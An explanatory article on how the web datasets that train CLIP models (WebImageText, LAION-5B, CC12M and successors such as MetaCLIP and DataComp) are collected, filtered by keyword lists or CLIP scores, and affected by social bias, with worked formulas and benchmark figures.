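# Curating and filtering the web datasets that train CLIP models (LAION-5B, WebImageText, CC12M)

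## What these datasets are and how they are built

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a kind of AI model that measures how well text fits a picture. OpenAI introduced the first CLIP models in January 2021, and other groups have since trained many more in the same way. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. People use CLIP models to search images by description and to sort them into categories chosen at the time of use. The models are also components of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

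CLIP models learn from image-text pairs, each made up of an image and the text found with it on the web. The datasets contain from twelve million to several billion pairs, too many to check by hand, so their builders rely on automatic rules to decide what to include. The web also contains pornography, illegal images, private photographs and stereotypes, which can end up in the data. Three datasets come up often: WebImageText, which OpenAI assembled for the original CLIP; LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION; and CC12M (Conceptual 12M), from Google.

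### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP models train on batches of image-text pairs. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, the task is to pick the text that belongs to a given image from 32,768 random candidates.

A batch of three is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it holds a photo of a husky captioned "dog in the snow", a photo of a chair captioned "green chair", and a photo of a woman in hospital scrubs captioned "nurse on night shift". The encoders produce three image embeddings and three text embeddings. Comparing every image with every caption gives nine cosine similarities $s_{ij}$, where $i$ numbers the images and $j$ the captions. Three of the nine belong to true pairs and six to mismatches. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

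$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/T}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/T}}\right]$$

Here $N$ is 3, and $T$, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$, and the second is that of choosing the right image for caption $i$. If all nine similarities are equal, as they roughly are before training, every probability is 1/3 and the loss is ln 3, about 1.10. If the similarity is 0.3 for true pairs and 0.1 for mismatches, then with $T = 0.1$ every probability is 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. The original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used this two-way loss with batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and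 32,767 wrong ones.

The formula doesn't specify which part of a picture a word refers to. For the third pair, CLIP can lower the loss by using any feature that distinguishes the photo from the husky and the chair, such as the scrubs, the hospital corridor, or the person being a woman. One pair makes little difference, but if most captions containing "nurse" accompany pictures of women, a woman's appearance helps predict the word, and the embedding of "nurse" moves towards pictures of women. CLIP learns what a mangosteen looks like in the same way, so one kind of learning can't be switched off without the other.

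Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how much of a model's gender bias follows directly from such counts. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million pairs. For each of some two thousand social roles and occupations, they computed the share of women among the matching images that showed only women or only men. They then compared these shares with how strongly CLIP models trained on the same data associated each word with one gender. A linear fit accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' bias, leaving about a third to less direct causes. Results for Stable Diffusion were similar. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with non-white people.

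### Captions from web pages, images behind links

The captions in LAION-5B and CC12M are alt-text, the description in a page's HTML that is displayed if an image fails to load. Screen readers use it for people who cannot see the picture, and search engines use it to index the page, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explain in *LAION-5B* (2022). The quality of alt-text varies widely. One LAION caption for a photo of Tokyo reads "pink, japan, aesthetic image", and others contain product tags or keywords meant for search engines.

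Stricter filtering rules give better captions but fewer of them. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked two annotators to rate 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M. The captions fitted well in 76.6% of cases, compared with 90.3% for CC3M, the smaller and stricter predecessor. Google accepted this drop in order to cover a wider range of concepts. For example, the word "mangosteen" never occurs in CC3M but occurs 212 times in CC12M.

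LAION took its raw material from Common Crawl, a public web archive that has been crawling since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. When LAION-5B came out, a recent snapshot covered around 3 billion pages. LAION's software read the image tags in the archive's metadata files, kept those with alt-text, and detected the language of that text. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images from their original addresses, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the 50 billion candidates that LAION started from would take four to six months.

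Each entry in the dataset LAION published afterwards holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, but not the image itself. LAION's *Questions, answered* adds that other people used LAION's tools to rebuild any copies that contain images. CC12M is also distributed as a file of addresses and captions. Anyone training on either dataset has to download the images first, and some of the addresses no longer work.

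The losses are large and vary between copies. CC12M had 12,423,374 pairs when Google extracted it in May 2020. The copy used in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) had 9,703,885, and the one used in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) had 7,277,079, or 59% of the original. *ITO* (2026) reports 10.97 million. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used 10.9 million pairs from a copy that had been on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, since 2021. A paper's date is therefore a poor guide to how complete its data are, and the training sets of two models "trained on CC12M" may differ by more than three million pairs. The missing pairs are probably not a random sample, since a shop's product photo presumably disappears sooner than a museum's.

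Link-only datasets are also vulnerable to data poisoning, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out. Whoever gains control of an abandoned address can put a different picture there, and the next person to download the dataset will train on it. Storing a fingerprint of each original file guards against this, because downloaders can reject a file that has changed. LAION (2024) computed such fingerprints for the LAION-5B images in early 2023. Anyone who builds a copy would do well to keep the fingerprints, the download date and the exact number of pairs.

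Distributing a dataset as links also limits how far its publisher can correct it. LAION can delete an entry from its list, but this does not remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

### WebImageText, LAION-5B and CC12M side by side

OpenAI describes WebImageText only in a few passages of the original CLIP paper and a paragraph or two of its *Model Card*, the information sheet that accompanies the CLIP models. LAION-5B and CC12M each have their own paper.

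| | WebImageText | LAION-5B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 400 million pairs | 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion English, 2.26 billion in other languages, 1.27 billion of no clear language | 12.4 million pairs |
| Source | A handful of crawled websites, plus existing sets such as YFCC100M (Flickr photos) | Common Crawl | A custom web crawl |
| Selection rule | Text matches one of about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query | CLIP score above a threshold | Rules on image size and shape, on caption length and grammar, and on overlap between caption and detected image content |
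| Safety step | Crawling only of sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images | Removal of suspected illegal images; scores for sexual and other inappropriate content | Removal of images that trigger pornography detectors |
| Text changes | None documented | None documented | A neutral token in place of personal names, in about 25% of captions |
| Availability | No release | Original offline since December 2023; cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (5.5 billion pairs), since August 2024 for users who register | Public list of links and captions, free for any purpose |

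OpenAI released the CLIP models trained on WebImageText but stated in the model card that it would not release the dataset, which is sometimes mistaken for open because the models are. Outsiders therefore cannot count or audit its image-text pairs, and every entry in its column relies on OpenAI's own account. LAION set out to give researchers a public substitute, but *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that it imitated WebImageText and used OpenAI's CLIP model as its filter. What that model had learned from WebImageText about which images and texts match therefore helped determine which pairs entered LAION-5B.

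"WIT" can mean either OpenAI's WebImageText or Wikipedia Image Text, an unrelated public dataset with 5.5 million English pairs and around 36 million across all languages. Schuhmann and colleagues include both in one size comparison and list the Wikipedia set as public and OpenAI's as private, so a WIT file that anyone can download is the Wikipedia set.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) describes CC12M as revised to remove mentions of social groups or names. But Google's own paper on CC12M reports only that names were replaced, and gives privacy as the reason.

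Parts of LAION-5B went into two of the best-known open projects, OpenCLIP (an open-source reproduction of CLIP) and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The LAION data remain in use in 2026. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the LAION family the most common choice for reproducing CLIP, and *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) counts LAION-5B among the largest public image-text datasets. The original has become harder to get because Hugging Face blocked a copy of it and directs users to the new version (*Access to this dataset has been disabled*).

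CC12M is still used for experiments and is small enough for a university group to handle. Besides the CLIP studies above, *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trained a combined recognition and image-generation model on 11.3 million of its pairs. WebImageText is still used indirectly, through the CLIP models OpenAI trained on it. In August 2026, Hugging Face's page for one of these models showed 6.4 million downloads in a month.

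Newer collections are larger or better than all three. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) lists Google's WebLI, with 10 billion pairs in 109 languages, and DFN-5B, whose builders trained a separate model to choose the pairs.

### Removing, tagging, rewriting and reweighting

People tend to call everything a builder does to unwanted material "filtering". The word covers four operations with different results.

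Dataset builders can remove an unwanted image and its caption, or keep the pair and tag it with a score or label. Google removed pairs from CC12M if the image triggered its pornography detectors, so later users cannot tell which images were removed or how often the detectors were wrong. LAION-5B gives each entry an NSFW score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the image is pornographic or sexualised. The classifier flagged about 3% of the images, and a user who ignores the score trains on those too. LAION chose tagging so that researchers could study the material and decide for themselves whether to use it.

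Rewriting changes only the caption. When CC12M replaces a person's name with a neutral token, the person's face is still in the image. Reweighting changes how often training uses an image-caption pair, without altering the image or caption. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reweighting in *CLIP the Bias* to even out the numbers of men and women and to break the link between gender and occupation.

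These categories overlap somewhat. Giving an example a weight of zero has the same effect as removing it, and the balancing in *CLIP the Bias* discarded about 10% of the examples. The cap in WebImageText leaves out individual pairs, but its purpose is to keep common subjects from crowding out rare ones.

### Representation bias and association bias

A filter that judges one image-caption pair at a time is of limited use against social bias, because the bias often lies in the makeup of the whole dataset. A photo of a male pilot captioned "pilot" is accurate and harmless, but a model trained on millions of such pairs, with hardly any female pilots among them, learns to associate pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish two ways a dataset's makeup can be skewed.

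Representation bias means that one group appears more often than another. One formula for measuring it compares each group's share of the data, $E[s_k]$, with a target share $\pi_k$ that the builder must choose, and takes the largest gap: $\max_k |\pi_k - E[s_k]|$. In LAION-400M, a classifier used by Girrbach and colleagues labeled about 42% of the detected people as male and 35% as female, with the rest mixed or unclear.

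Association bias means that a concept appears more often with one group than with another. The formula here takes the largest difference, across all groups and concepts, between how often a concept $y_r$ occurs when group $k$ is present and how often it occurs when the group is absent: $\max_{k,r} |E[y_r \mid s_k=1] - E[y_r \mid s_k=0]|$. Girrbach and colleagues, who use a ratio instead of a difference, found that the share of men among LAION-400M images whose captions contain a crime-related word was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole.

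Fixing the first problem does not fix the second, because a dataset in which half the people are women can still show every surgeon as a man.

Both definitions also apply to a trained model, with the model's outputs in place of the counts. When OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP face photographs and labels that included crime-related ones, it put 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces into the crime categories. The gap of 6.7 percentage points is an association bias in the model.

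### The order of the steps

A builder who used every method would work in roughly this order:

1. Collect image addresses and captions, and detect the language of each caption.
2. Download the images, and drop duplicates, tiny files and very short captions.
3. Select pairs with a keyword list, a CLIP score, or rules about the image and its caption.
4. Remove suspected illegal images, and remove or tag sexual, violent and hateful content.
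5. Remove or rewrite personal data.
6. Balance social groups by resampling or reweighting.
7. Publish the result, usually as links with captions and scores.

No dataset in the table went through all seven steps, and the order varies. Google ran its pornography detectors alongside its checks on image size and shape, before it compared images with captions. LAION downloaded its candidate images before it examined their content, so its machines fetched whatever the addresses served. The dataset had been public for well over a year before it was checked against lists of known illegal files.

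## Choosing pairs with a keyword list

A web crawl yields far more image-text pairs than dataset builders want for training, and many of the captions are useless. Keyword-list curation is one way to choose among the pairs. The builder writes a long list of words and phrases, keeps the pairs whose captions contain at least one of them, and caps the number of pairs each entry can contribute. OpenAI selected WebImageText this way, and Meta later published a reconstruction of the method called MetaCLIP.

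### OpenAI's 500,000 entries

OpenAI collected its own data because the public alternatives were too small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, both labeled by paid workers, had about 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of the titles were camera filenames such as "20160716_113957.JPG". OpenAI kept only the photos with a title or description in ordinary English, which left 15 million.

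According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI added two-word phrases whose words appear together much more often than chance would predict, and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Finally, it added any missing synsets (sets of words with the same meaning) from WordNet, a database of English. OpenAI included up to 20,000 pairs for each entry.

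OpenAI searched for keywords in the caption text alone and trained on the whole caption. Earlier projects had typed keywords into image search engines, which have their own vision systems, and had used the keyword as the label.

OpenAI disclosed little else about the selection. It did not publish the list, the names of the websites it crawled, the size of the pool, or the thresholds for phrases and article titles. It also did not explain how it picked 20,000 pairs when an entry had more, or whether matching was case-sensitive. Anyone repeating the procedure has to guess at all of these.

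### Meta's reconstruction, step by step

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) followed OpenAI's description as literally as they could and made their own choices where it was incomplete. Their list also has 500,000 entries.

| Source | Entries | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet synsets | 86,654 | All of them |
| Single words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences |
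| Two-word phrases in English Wikipedia | 100,646 | Pointwise mutual information of at least 30 |
| Wikipedia article titles | 61,235 | View frequency of at least 70 |

The first two rules come from OpenAI, and Meta estimated the last two thresholds. OpenAI had also used pointwise mutual information to pick its phrases. Meta set its threshold for this measure to get about 100,000 phrases and filled the remaining places with article titles. Meta had no search volumes for Wikipedia, so it used page views from 26 randomly chosen days between 2018 and 2022.

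As a shortcut, Meta also tried building the list from the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions themselves. The results were worse because the rarer entries were full of misspellings and sloppy writing. Part of the method's value apparently comes from the editors of the dictionary and the encyclopedia.

Next, a program checks which entries occur in each caption as substrings. It discards pairs whose captions contain none, such as "cudd2008" or "product-img", and keeps about half of the English pairs. On GitHub, varadgunjal (2023) asked in *Confusion regarding construction of 400M dataset* whether the program ignores case. The maintainer replied that it does not, since "DOG" in capitals is more likely to come from a bad source such as spam. "Image" and "image" are therefore separate entries, each with its own cap.

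Then the program counts the matches. Meta's first pool, drawn from 15 Common Crawl snapshots, held 1.6 billion matching pairs and 5.6 billion matches, or about 3.5 per caption. The number of matches varied widely between entries. "Of" matched 120 million captions and "photo" 54 million, while 114,000 entries matched none. The 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches each made up 3.2% of the list but accounted for 94.5% of all matches.

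Sampling is the last step. If entry $e$ has $c_e$ matches and the cap is $t$, the entry selects each of its pairs with probability

$$p_e = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{c_e}\right)$$

The program tries the entries in a caption one by one, and the pair goes into the dataset as soon as one of them selects it. The probability of keeping a pair whose caption contains the set of entries $E$ is therefore

$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e \in E}(1 - p_e)$$

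This rule selected 400 million pairs, the size of WebImageText, when applied to the first pool with a cap of 20,000. Meta had adjusted the size of the pool until it got that number, as the maintainer explained in the same GitHub thread, so the match is not evidence that Meta recovered OpenAI's procedure. Meta did this to estimate how large OpenAI's pool had been. The resulting estimate of 1.6 billion is only good if OpenAI's websites resembled Common Crawl.

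None of these steps needs the images, so a builder can run them before downloading any. In Meta's pipeline, matching removed about 50% of the English pairs and sampling removed about 77% of the rest. That left roughly one image in ten to download, a large reduction for a crawl with more than 300 billion candidate links.

### What the cap does to words for people

Suppose "woman" occurs in 20 million captions, "pilot" in 1 million, and "luthier" (a maker of stringed instruments) in 5,000. The cap is 20,000.

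| Entries in the caption | Calculation | Probability of keeping the pair |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 20,000 / 20,000,000 | 0.001 |
| pilot | 20,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| woman, pilot | 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 | about 0.021 |
| luthier | 5,000 is below the cap | 1 |
| woman, luthier | 1 − 0.999 × 0 | 1 |

The cap removes nearly all the captions in which "woman" is the only entry, but it keeps every caption that also contains "luthier", because a single rare entry is enough to keep a pair. It mostly removes generic stock photos and shop listings.

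The cap limits only the pairs that a word brings in by itself. "Photo" selects about 20,000 pairs, but other entries can bring in many more captions that include the word. One surviving caption that Xu and colleagues list is "photo of antique silver top break revolver". Their statement that only 20,000 of 54 million texts containing "photo" remain therefore doesn't follow from their rule.

A rare combination of two common words gets no such protection, so the association bias in the pool passes into the dataset almost unchanged. Suppose 10,000 captions in the pool contain "woman" and "pilot", 90,000 contain "man" and "pilot", and "man" also has 20 million matches. The rule keeps about 210 of the captions with "woman" and 1,890 of those with "man", so women are still 10% of the pilots. Doubling the count for "man" to 40 million would raise the women's share only to about 10.2%, because nearly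 all of these pairs are kept for matching "pilot".

The result would be different if "female pilot" had its own entry in the list. If the phrase had 5,000 matches, all 5,000 pairs would stay, and captions about women would outnumber the 1,890 about men. There might be no entry for "male pilot", because English speakers rarely write it. A keyword list can shift the proportions of social groups a good deal in either direction, depending on which phrases it includes, even if nobody designed it with those groups in mind.

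### Accuracy against WebImageText

The usual test is zero-shot classification on ImageNet, in which the model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using only the category names, without training on ImageNet's labeled examples. Meta trained the same small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on several versions of the data, showing it 12.8 billion pairs each time, counting repeats.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
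|---|---|---|
| Raw web pairs, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Raw web pairs, English | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Matched to the list, no cap | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Matched to the list, no cap | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| Matched to the list, cap of 20,000 | 400 million | 65.5% |
| WebImageText | 400 million | 63.4% |

At equal size, matching added 3.4 points and the cap another 4.7. The capped set beat the full matched pool, which was four times as large. The exact cap hardly mattered. A cap of 15,000 gave 65.5%, and a cap of 35,000 gave 65.4%.

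Two larger models also scored higher when trained on Meta's data than on OpenAI's, with 70.8% against 68.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.2% against 75.5% for ViT-L/14. The average over 26 tasks was also higher with Meta's data at every model size. However, the ViT-L/14 trained on Meta's pairs did worse than OpenAI's on handwritten digits (61.7% against 76.4%) and facial expressions (46.5% against 56.9%). Meta had blurred faces before training, which probably explains the gap on facial expressions.

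These comparisons can't separate the effect of the list from that of the pool, because OpenAI and Meta drew on different websites. The pool clearly matters. When Meta applied the same method to the public pool of DataComp, another project that builds image-text datasets, training on a billion selected pairs gave no better results overall than training on 400 million from Meta's own crawl. Xu and colleagues suspect that DataComp's software missed good pages because it collected only image addresses beginning with "http", not the relative addresses that many sites use.

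Meta then scaled up to all 90 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2023. A cap of 20,000 kept 1 billion of the 10.7 billion matching pairs, and a cap of 170,000 kept 2.5 billion. Average accuracy with ViT-L/14 was almost the same (70.2% and 69.8%), but the tighter cap did better on bird species (83.1% against 80.1%) and flowers (84.7% against 81.8%). These results favor a low cap for a builder who cares about rare categories, even if the pool could supply more data.

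Meta's main argument for the list is that, unlike filtering by CLIP score, it needs no existing model. In workshop slides, Yih (2026), who worked on MetaCLIP's successor, calls CLIP-score filtering a circular dependency, because getting the data to train a good model already requires a good model. According to the slides, the Meta systems that build on this line of work include the language model Llama 3 and the segmentation model SAM 3.

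### One list and one cap per language

A list built from English Wikipedia and the English WordNet matches few captions in other languages, except those containing names or words with the same spelling. Meta also discarded every caption that its language detector did not label as English. In the crawl for the later MetaCLIP 2, only about 44% of captions were English, so this rule would have removed more than half of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its data lean towards developed countries and towards younger, male internet users, though it attributes this to who is online and not to the list.

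*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a separate keyword list for each language, using WordNets in 31 languages and Wikipedia text in 329. A detector identifies the language of each caption, and the program then searches the caption only for entries from that language's list. Separate lists avoid confusion between identical strings in different languages, such as "mit", which means "with" in German but may refer to a university in English.

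A cap of 20,000 or 170,000 would have little effect on a language with few captions, so MetaCLIP 2 sets a separate cap for each language. It chooses each cap so that entries below it account for as close as possible to 6% of matches, the approximate share in the English data. Suppose a language has five entries with 10, 20, 70, 400 and 1,500 matches, for a total of 2,000. The three rarest entries account for 100 matches, or 5%, which is as close to 6% as these counts allow. The cap is therefore 70, and a pair that matches the most common entry has about a 1 in 21 chance of being selected through it.

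In tests with the small ViT-B/32 model, using the English cap for every language gave 61.1% on ImageNet, and separate caps raised this to 64.7%. An English-only model still scored higher, at 67.5%. Adding other languages stopped lowering accuracy only with a much larger model, ViT-H/14, and 2.3 times as many training pairs. That model reached 81.3%, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on the English part alone. With ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI released, adding the other languages still lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so a group with a small budget that needs only English has little reason to add them.

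The wider lists also improved coverage of the world outside English-speaking countries, though unevenly. ViT-H/14's accuracy on a landmark test rose from 52.8% to 65.8% without more training pairs. On Dollar Street, a set of photos of household objects from around the world, its accuracy stayed at 37.2%, and more training raised it only to 37.9%. A list built from Wikipedia may help more with landmarks because they tend to have their own articles, while a family's stove does not.

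### Names, slurs and group words on the list

Words get onto the list by frequency, so it includes many words for people. Xu and colleagues give examples such as "Kunta Kinte", the enslaved hero of the novel *Roots*, with 201 matches, the surname "vikernes" with 33, and "barry" with about 10,000. All three are below the cap, so the filter keeps every caption that contains them. The rule favors captions with uncommon names over captions that just mention a man or a woman. WebImageText evidently contained many names too. Without any special training for the task, the largest CLIP model in OpenAI's test picked the right name for 59.2% of celebrity photos when choosing from 100 names, and for 43.3% when choosing from 1,000.

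The program samples matches for social-group words at very different rates, depending on how common each word is. "Black" with a capital B had 33 million matches, so the word selects each match with a probability of only 0.0006. Many of these captions presumably describe shoes or phones, and the program can't distinguish them from captions about people. "Queer" had about 19,000 matches, just under the cap, so the program keeps them all.

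The four rules for building the list don't screen out slurs. Any slur with a WordNet synset or 100 occurrences in English Wikipedia qualifies, and if it is rare in captions, the rule for choosing pairs keeps every pair that contains it. Xu has posted the list on Hugging Face as a file of about 8 megabytes, so anyone building a dataset can search it for offensive terms before using it.

A caption containing a slur can still enter the dataset after the slur is deleted from the list, because other words in the caption can match other entries. For example, none of the 196 car model names in one standard test matched an entry in Meta's first pool, yet the ViT-L/14 model trained on the selected pairs identified 84.7% of the cars. To keep a slur out of the data, the builder needs a separate step that drops captions containing it.

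### Images that nobody has looked at

Selecting pairs by keyword does not filter for safety. A pornographic picture captioned "beach wedding" passes as easily as a real wedding photo. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls OpenAI's pairs "unfiltered and uncurated", despite the keyword list and the cap, and attributes many of the model's social biases to them.

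Meta added safety filters outside the algorithm. For the first MetaCLIP, it removed links to illegal domains and captions with sexual or otherwise unsafe keywords, then ran an internal classifier that sorts inappropriate images into 96 types of dangerous content. Chuang and colleagues also ran a safety classifier, as well as a face detector to remove biometric data. Their "no-filter philosophy" refers to removing the English-only rule. Anyone who uses only the published matching and sampling code gets none of these safety filters.

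The list indirectly improves the fit between images and captions. Meta asked annotators to rate how well the text described the image, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 random pairs from the capped data and 100 from the uncapped data. The average score was 4.41 with the cap and 3.72 without it. Captions with rare, concrete words are more likely to name something visible than captions that match only "1" or "photo".

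Balancing the captions does not balance the images, according to *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), because web captions often fail to describe what is in the image. The paper therefore also groups similar images into clusters and samples evenly from them. A picture of a bag of dog food captioned "golden retriever" can still end up in the dataset, since neither kind of balancing compares an image with its own caption.

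## Keeping only captions that match their images

CLIP-score filtering compares each caption with its own image, which a keyword list does not do. A trained CLIP model turns both into embeddings, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the cosine similarity between the embeddings, called the CLIP score, is above a threshold. LAION used this method to select the image-caption pairs in LAION-5B.

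### LAION-5B, from 50 billion pairs to 6 billion

After extracting image links and alt-text from Common Crawl, LAION used the language detector CLD3 to sort the captions into English, other languages, and those whose language it couldn't confidently identify, which were often names of products or places. LAION then downloaded the images and dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with redundant, oversized and potentially malicious files.

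Schuhmann and colleagues scored the remaining English pairs with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and all other remaining pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP from another research group. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This reduced the dataset from about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

For an image embedding $x$ and a caption embedding $y$, the score is

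$$\frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

LAION would keep a photo of a husky captioned "dog in the snow" if the pair scored 0.31. If the caption were "free shipping on all orders", the score might be 0.12, and LAION would discard a good photo along with its useless caption. A photo of a bag of dog food captioned "golden retriever" could still pass if the bag has a retriever printed on it.

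Similarity scores can reach 1, but how high a well-matched pair scores depends on the model. *Who's in and who's out?* reports that the best-matching 30% of pairs in the DataComp project's pool score above 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and above 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A builder who switches to the larger model but keeps LAION's threshold of 0.28 therefore filters more strictly than intended. It is safer to decide what share of the pool to keep and calculate the threshold from that.

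LAION published the score of every pair it kept, so users can raise the threshold later, but they can't lower it because LAION didn't save the raw data. Schuhmann and colleagues suspect that ViT-L/14 would have kept fewer mismatched pairs and discarded fewer matching ones, but OpenAI hadn't released it when they started. ViT-L/14 is also slower. One A100 graphics processor handles about 1,800 images per second with ViT-B/32 and 312 with ViT-L/14, so scoring 50 billion images would take roughly 320 processor-days with the small model and 1,850 with the large one.

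### A closed model choosing an open dataset

The CLIP model used to filter LAION-5B's English pairs was trained on the unreleased WebImageText, so gaps in that dataset can carry over into LAION-5B. For example, a photo of a regional dish might be captioned with its correct local name. If WebImageText contained few pictures of the dish, the model can't match the name to the food, so the pair scores low and is discarded. A model trained on the filtered data will also struggle to recognize the dish, and using it to filter another dataset repeats the problem. Outsiders can't determine how often this happened in LAION-5B because neither WebImageText nor the discarded pairs are available.

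Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that curating a dataset with CLIP brings CLIP's flaws and biases into it. OpenAI's model card lists any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope, and *Who's in and who's out?* argues that using CLIP to filter a deployed model's training data is such a use.

The filter may also limit how good the resulting models can get. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues (2023) point out that models trained on the English part of LAION-5B needed much more compute to match the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's models, even though that dataset is more than five times the size of WebImageText.

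### DataComp's contest between filters

LAION chose one filter and published the result, which left open whether another filter would have done better. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing filters. Participants all start from the same pool, called CommonPool, and choose a subset. The benchmark fixes the training code and the total number of training examples, counting repeats. At the largest scale, training makes two passes over a subset of 6.4 billion pairs, or four passes over a subset of 3.2 billion. The benchmark then evaluates the resulting CLIP model on 38 tests.

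DataComp built its CommonPool dataset by extracting about 88 billion distinct candidate image-text pairs from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. It tried to download 40 billion of them and got 16.8 billion. It removed about 19% as sexual or toxic and about 3% as near-copies of test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. It did not check whether the captions matched their images. The smallest version of CommonPool has 12.8 million pairs, and a training run on it takes four hours on one A100. A run at full size takes 81 hours on 512 A100s.

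The team tried several simple filters:

- **Basic rules:** an English caption of more than two words and five characters, and an image more than 200 pixels on its shorter side and less than three times as long as it is wide.
- **Text:** a caption containing the name of an ImageNet category.
- **Image:** a picture that falls into the same cluster as an ImageNet training picture, after sorting all the images into 100,000 clusters by their embeddings.
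- **CLIP score:** a score above a threshold. Keeping about the top 30% worked best.

The table shows results for ViT-L/14 after 12.8 billion training examples. The DFN-2B row comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained a separate network to choose the pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
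| CommonPool, LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| CommonPool, top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| CommonPool, CLIP score and image clusters (DataComp-1B) | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| CommonPool, chosen by a filtering network (DFN-2B) | about 2 billion | 81.4% | 66.9% |
| WebImageText | 400 million | 75.5% | 61.7% |

Filtering produces a better model with the same amount of compute. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scored 79.2%, while a larger model trained on LAION's English pairs with nine times the compute scored 78.5%. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter removes.

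However, some of the gain is specific to ImageNet. The cluster filter picks pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and adding it to the CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the average over all tests by only 1.3. The advantage of filtering also seems to shrink with longer training. The best filter was 17.2 points ahead of the unfiltered pool on ImageNet after 1.28 billion examples and 6.9 points ahead after 12.8 billion, though the second model was also larger.

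### Networks trained only to filter

A more accurate CLIP model is not always a better filter. Fang and colleagues filtered a 128-million-pair version of CommonPool with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection, and one filter with ImageNet accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's models worked just as well as they did. Repeatedly filtering with the newest CLIP model and training another on the result is therefore not a reliable way to get better models.

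The quality of the filter's training data mattered far more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, replacing a growing share of them with raw pairs from Common Crawl. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small share of the data was raw, presumably because training on mismatched captions makes a model worse at spotting them. Beyond that point, the pairs the filters selected were only slightly better than unfiltered ones.

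They therefore trained a data filtering network, a model used only to select image-caption pairs. It is a small ViT-B/32 trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, from a private collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioning datasets, MS-COCO and Flickr30k. The 15% of CommonPool that it scored highest became DFN-2B. The same network selected DFN-5B from a larger pool of 42 billion pairs, and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the CLIP models.

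Here too, some of the improvement is on tests that were used to develop the filter. In a trial with 1.28 billion examples, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, while the average over 38 tests rose by one point.

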